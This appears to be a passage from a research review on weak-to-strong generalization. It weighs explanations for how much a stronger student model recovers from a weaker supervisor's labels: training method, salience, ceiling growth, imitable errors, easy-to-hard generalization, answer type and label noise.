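| 1 | Training method | Tested | Tested in mathematics, conjectured for the 2023 contrast |
| 2 | What larger students already know, and how salient the task is to them | Tested | Measured in mathematics, conjectured elsewhere |
| 3 | How fast the ceiling rises | Follows from the formula | Follows from the formula, but only together with the student's own gains |
| 4 | Imitable errors | Tested | Conjectured, with evidence against |
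| 5 | Supervisors that fail on hard examples | Tested with correct labels only | Conjectured |
| 6 | Type of answer | Conjectured | Conjectured, and not enough by itself |
| 7 | Noise in the correct labels | Tested indirectly | Conjectured, with evidence against |

### Training method

The clearest evidence comes from mathematics. Recovery rose between 3 and 14 billion parameters when Bao and colleagues used on-policy distillation alone, but it was flat or fell slightly when students first copied the teacher's solutions for one pass. The copying step used 20,000 additional prompts, but the teacher, students and test problems were the same in both versions, so the subject matter cannot explain the difference.

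Smaller changes to the method also matter. In Bao and colleagues' main runs, the reward depended only on the tokens the student had written. They also tried a loss that compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for every possible token. Both versions have the same target, but with the second, students peaked earlier and then declined more severely. If larger students lose more from close imitation, this loss would also tilt the curve of recovery against student size downwards, though that is a conjecture.

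On the 2023 tasks, new methods also changed the slope of the curves. The confidence loss slightly lowered recovery for small students on text tasks and greatly raised it for large ones, which made the curve steeper. In chess, accuracy kept rising with student size under bootstrapping, whereas it had leveled off under direct training.

It is less clear whether the training recipes explain why text and chess differ. Training on each task with the other's recipe would show how much the recipe matters, but Burns and colleagues report no such run. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained chess students for a single pass and saw no steady fall in PGR, but they also changed the models and prompts and used LoRA.

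LoRA is probably not the reason. Burns and colleagues tried it at several settings and saw no improvement over ordinary finetuning. Stronger weight decay and dropout, which are commonly used to limit overfitting, did not help significantly either. The group did not fully tune these methods, so the results are weak evidence against them.

Recovery depends on the task even when the method is fixed. The best method found by Anthropic's AI agents recovered only half as much of the performance gap on code as on mathematics.

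### What larger students already know

In mathematics, larger students' higher starting scores account for the whole rise in performance gap recovered (PGR). The largest models could do many of the text tasks after five examples. Both findings suggest that recovery rises when the concept behind a task becomes more salient to larger students, because they then have less to learn from the weak labels.

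The gain from generative finetuning on reward modeling is good evidence that salience affects how much a student recovers. But salience would explain the flat curve only if it grew too slowly with model size on this task to raise recovery, and Burns and colleagues did not measure that.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) provides an extreme case. It presents a method for drawing out what a model knows without any outside labels. To find the method's limits, the researchers built pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned the sun, and counted that one as better. The model was told only to judge which poem was better. The method inevitably failed, because mentioning the sun has nothing to do with what a model has learned about good poems.

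Weak labels would probably do better on the sun task, since even a rough supervisor's choices would reveal the pattern. The experiment therefore more closely matches rating conventions that the supervisor has barely learned.

Other features of the text can also compete with the one the task asks for. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers added a distracting feature to GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. When the distraction was sycophancy (agreeing with the user), most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. When it was punctuation, most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy, and when it was grammatical tense, most stayed within 2. The researchers attribute the difference to sycophancy being more salient to the model. In other tests, most methods followed the more salient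 feature even when the prompt asked for another.

These methods used either no labels or correct labels on easy examples, so the result applies only indirectly to weak supervision. It does suggest that a feature's salience is relative to that of other features. A larger student may represent a reply's quality more clearly, but also its length, tone and flattery. Recovery could then stay flat even though the student understands quality better. No one has tested this on OpenAI's reward-modeling data, as far as the published results show.

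Chess is the hardest case for this explanation. Larger models started with higher scores on the puzzles, so they already had some familiarity with the task, yet PGR still fell. Defenders of the explanation could reply that a model can predict human players' moves without the best move being salient to it. But without a separate measure of salience, that reply risks being circular, because low recovery would be the only evidence of low salience.

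Linear probes could measure salience. The test would be to train a probe with correct labels on each student before it is finetuned, then compare the probe's accuracy with the student's ceiling. If salience explains the 2023 curves, the gap between the two should shrink with student size on text tasks, widen on chess, and stay about the same on reward modeling. Burns and colleagues plotted probe accuracy against student size for several text datasets, but they reported no probe results for chess or reward modeling.

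### How fast the ceiling rises

When the ceiling rises between two student sizes, PGR rises if the student's gain divided by the ceiling's gain is larger than the smaller student's PGR, and falls if it is smaller. The table applies this test to four comparisons with published scores, using the smallest and largest students in each.

| Comparison | Ceiling's gain | Student's gain | Student's gain as a share | PGR, smallest student | PGR, largest student |
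|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 1.5B to 14B | about 23 points | 24.7 points | about 105% | 55% | about 80% |
| Chess, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 25.0 points | 27.5 points | 110% | 46% | 95% |
| Chess, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 16.8 points | 3.6 points | 21% | 67% | 38% |
| Images, DINO ResNet-50 to ViT | 11.2 points | 3.5 points | 31% | 58% | 42% |

The ceiling rose most in the two comparisons where PGR also rose, so a fast-rising ceiling does not necessarily make recovery fall. The Qwen3 ceilings at the larger sizes may be too low, but PGR still rises after a correction. If the largest student's ceiling is 48.2%, the best score any method achieved, the student's gain is 83% of the ceiling's gain, well above the starting PGR of 46%.

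In the 2023 experiments, the rising ceiling explains part of the fall in recovered performance on chess. It doesn't explain why larger students became more accurate on text but hardly did on chess. This explanation ranks third because its arithmetic is certain, but it takes as given the student's gains, which most need explaining.

### Whether the student can copy the supervisor's errors

Two supervisors with the same accuracy can make different kinds of mistakes. A student can learn to copy the mistakes of a supervisor that always rejects long answers, but there is no rule to learn if the supervisor makes the same number of mistakes at random. Burns and colleagues tested how much this difference matters in three sets of controlled experiments.

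The simplest experiment used classifiers on the SciQ science questions. The researchers ran the questions through a medium-sized model from the GPT-4 family and recorded its internal representation of each one as a list of numbers. Each supervisor was a linear classifier that could use only the first part of the list, while its student could use more. The student could reproduce the supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra numbers. Each supervisor trained on 10,000 examples and labeled another 13,000, giving a definite answer for each.

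They compared three kinds of labels:

- **Perfectly imitable errors.** With the supervisor's own labels, students were hardly more accurate than the supervisor. They agreed with it far more often than it was right, which means they had learned many of its mistakes. Agreement still fell short of 100%, probably because the training data was limited and the classifiers had a light penalty on large weights.
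- **Random errors.** The researchers took the correct labels and flipped enough of them at random to match each supervisor's accuracy. Students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels themselves.
- **Both at once.** They took a supervisor that used the first 300 numbers and flipped some of its labels at random. The student ended up close to that supervisor's original accuracy, so it had filtered out the random errors and kept the regular ones.

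The second set of experiments used finetuned language models and several text datasets. For each dataset, the researchers made six sets of labels with the same error rate. One set came from the real weak supervisor. For each of the others, they started with correct labels and flipped those of random examples, the longest examples, the shortest examples, the examples on which the ceiling model was least confident, or the examples it got right with the most confidence. PGR varied widely between the six sets.

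The kind of label error also affected how students' performance changed during training. With a real supervisor, students often improved at first and then began to learn its mistakes. When the longest examples had the wrong labels, students picked up the mistakes much faster. With random errors, they often kept improving throughout.

In the last experiment, the researchers made the weak labels trivial to copy by adding a sentence to every prompt that gave the label away, such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The questions and the weak labels stayed the same. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original prompts to 0.002 ± 0.003. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, though the confidence loss still helped noticeably on several tasks.

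Theory supports the same conclusion. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) shows that students improve on a teacher when they cannot fit its mistakes without making additional ones. If each example the teacher gets wrong resembles many that it gets right, a student that treats similar examples alike can copy the mistake only by getting the similar examples wrong too.

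Li and Cai show that, for linear students, PGR can vary widely even with the same supervisor accuracy and the same ceiling, depending on how much of the supervisor's error the student can represent. If the supervisor has a squared error of 10 and the student would have an error of 2 with correct labels, the student's final error can be anything from 2 to 12, which gives a PGR between 100% and −25%.

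Imitable errors are thus the best-tested influence on the amount recovered, but they rank lower here because they don't explain well why recovery rises, falls or stays flat as the student grows. Burns and colleagues found that agreement between student and supervisor fell with student size on all three tasks. Imitation could have accounted for both the chess and text curves if larger students had been better at copying mistakes on chess and worse at it on text. Students of every size copied some mistakes, since agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, but larger students copied less even though they had more capacity to fit the labels. On text, the decline in agreement was especially strong on the examples that the supervisor got wrong.

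If less copying always meant more recovery, PGR would have risen on all three tasks. It helps to write out how copying affects accuracy. Let r be the share of the supervisor's right answers that the student keeps, e the share of its errors that the student copies, and h the share of the remaining errors that the student replaces with the right answer. The student's accuracy is then

s = w · r + (1 − w) · (1 − e) · h

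On a yes/no task, h is always 1, because rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one. Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, and a small student copies 90% of the supervisor's right answers and 70% of its errors. The student's accuracy is 66%, and its agreement with the supervisor is 82%. If a larger student copies the same right answers but only 45% of the errors, agreement drops to 72% and accuracy rises to 76%.

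Suppose a chess supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles, and students that reject a wrong move find the right one 20% of the time. A small student that keeps 70% of the supervisor's right moves and copies 50% of its wrong ones solves 22%. A larger student that keeps 60% and copies 40% also solves about 22%. Agreement falls by 10 points, as on the yes/no task, but accuracy barely changes.

Under the formula, falling agreement is compatible with rising, falling or flat recovery, but the formula does not explain why disagreeing with the supervisor helped more on some tasks than on others. On reward modeling h is also 1, so the number of possible answers cannot explain the low recovery there. Since PGR did not rise, either larger students rejected many of the supervisor's right answers along with its wrong ones, or the ceiling rose as quickly as their performance.

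Li and Cai construct two situations with different correct answers. The supervisor's outputs are the same in both situations, and so are the student's, but PGR is −44% in one and 29% in the other. A researcher who saw every output of both models, but no correct answers, could not tell which situation applied.

Another of the 2023 experiments counts against the simple view that students improve whenever they imitate their supervisor less. Burns and colleagues added random noise to the weak labels, which made students reproduce the labels less well, especially early in training, but did not improve their performance. Reducing imitation seems to help only when the student has a better answer to replace the copied one.

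Goel and colleagues measured how differently the student and supervisor err before training. Across 12 model pairs, students gained more on tasks where their answers overlapped less with the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but only −0.35 after the researchers adjusted for the accuracy gap between the models. These correlations do not show that different knowledge caused the larger gains, and the students were too close in size to show how gains change with size.

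### When the supervisor fails on the hard examples

A small supervisor may label easy examples well but give nearly useless labels on hard ones. Recovery then depends on whether the student can generalize from easy examples to hard ones. The 2023 tests that used correct labels on easy examples fit this idea. Large text models often did well across the full range of difficulty, but chess models did not improve on the hardest puzzles.

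A later study supports the text half of that contrast. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) compares Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on MMLU, a test of school and university subjects. At all three sizes, training on easy questions gave close to 100% of the benefit of training on hard ones. Performance on hard questions began to decline only when the training questions were much easier than the test questions.

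These results use correct labels throughout, and their curve is flat. If easy training data works almost perfectly for a model with 7 billion parameters, a larger model has little room to improve. The rise in the 2023 text results would then have to come from smaller models, larger gaps in difficulty, or something other than easy labels.

The evidence that models generalize from easy to hard examples on text has also become less favourable. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used a statistical method from educational testing to rate the difficulty of examples in six datasets from the answers of thousands of language models. They found that neither easy nor hard training data consistently improved performance across the whole range of difficulty. Their ratings measure difficulty for models rather than for people, which may partly explain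 why their results disagree with earlier work. It is therefore too simple to say that models generalize from easy to hard on text but not in chess.

The content of the easy examples may matter more than how easy they are. According to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024), the useful examples contain both an easy and a hard pattern. The supervisor uses the easy pattern to label them correctly, and the student learns the hard pattern from them, so it can then handle examples that have only the hard pattern. A science question might contain both a telltale keyword and the reasoning that leads to the answer. A simple back-rank checkmate, by contrast, may contain little that helps a model find a quiet queen move. If examples with both patterns are common in text and rare in chess, that could explain why student accuracy rose on text tasks and levelled off on chess,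 but nobody has measured how common they are in the 2023 datasets.

The training method also affects this kind of generalization. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports an experiment in which models trained on graph problems with at most 14 nodes and edges in total, then attempted larger ones. Every training method except plain supervised finetuning improved performance on the larger problems, and a form of reinforcement learning worked best. The 2023 students all learned by supervised finetuning, so a failure on hard chess puzzles may be partly due to the training method rather than a fixed property of chess.

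Reward modeling has no similar test because OpenAI's comparisons have no difficulty ratings, so the explanation covers at most two of the three tasks.

### Type of answer and choice of test

In these cases, whether models choose between fixed answers or write answers out does not determine whether recovery rises or falls with student size. Chess and mathematics both require a written answer, but recovery rose with student size in one and fell in the other. Of the two tasks with two possible answers, text classification and reward modeling, only one showed rising recovery.

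The type of answer can still affect how much a student gains, through the term h in the formula above. To isolate this effect, a researcher could turn the chess puzzles into yes/no questions about whether a given move is the best one in the position. The models and their knowledge of chess would stay the same. If PGR still fell, the number of possible answers would not be the cause.

The choice of test data can matter as much as the choice of task. Among the students that Lu and Liu pretrained, recovery fell with size on familiar text but showed no clear trend on other text, so a curve's direction may hold for only one kind of test data.

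### Noise in the correct labels

People disagree about which chatbot reply is better, so even the "correct" labels for reward modeling contain noise. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) cites an earlier figure of 73% for agreement between two annotators on replies to general instructions. If each annotator independently picks the better reply with probability q, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², so 73% agreement implies that q is about 84%. A perfect judge of quality would then match one annotator's labels only about 84% of the time, which limits any measured ceiling.

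Random disagreement shrinks the measured gaps but not their ratio, so it should not lower PGR by itself. The same paper also tests noise in the training labels by swapping the preferred and rejected replies in a share of the comparisons. Reward models were fairly robust to this. On UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, swapping 30% of the labels even reduced the average gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy from 0.183 to 0.086. The pattern held for reward models of different sizes, so random noise is unlikely to cause a trend with size.

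Conventions shared by one group of raters may still be causing low recovery. Scoring the same supervisor, student and ceiling model against a second group's choices would help settle this. If the ceiling model lost much of its lead over the supervisor and the student did not, much of the unrecovered gap would be the first group's habits.
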